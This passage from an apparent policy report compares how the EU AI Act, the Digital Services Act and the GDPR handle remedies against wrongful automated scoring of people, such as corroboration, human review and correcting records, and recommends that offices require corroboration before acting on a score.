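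The GDPR also comes closest to letting people add to the record. They can ask for their personal data, have errors corrected, and add a statement to an incomplete record (Articles 15 and 16). They have to ask, though, and nothing requires the office to wait for their statement before it decides. Police work falls under a separate directive with similar but weaker rights.

| Remedy | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Digital Services Act | GDPR |
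|---|---|---|---|
| Hide identity or rewrite dialect | Not required | Not required | Partly: offices may use only the data they need |
| Adjust scores by group | Not required, though suppliers must counter bias | Not required | Not required |
| Seek corroboration | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Abstain and refer to a person | Partly: a person must be able to overrule the system | Partly: people must supervise complaints | Partly: human intervention on request |
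| Audit wrongful disbelief by group | Partly: suppliers must look for bias | Partly: error rates by language | Not required |
| See, correct and add to the record | Partly: an explanation afterwards | Partly: reasons and a complaint afterwards | Partly: access and correction on request |
| Keep the judgement out of software | Not required | Not required | Partly: limits on solely automated decisions |

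None of the three laws requires an office to look for corroboration before it acts on a score, although that remedy has the best evidence behind it. Detroit comes closer with its rule that police need other evidence before they put a matched face in a photo array. A benefits or asylum office could adopt the same rule for its own flags without waiting for December 2027.
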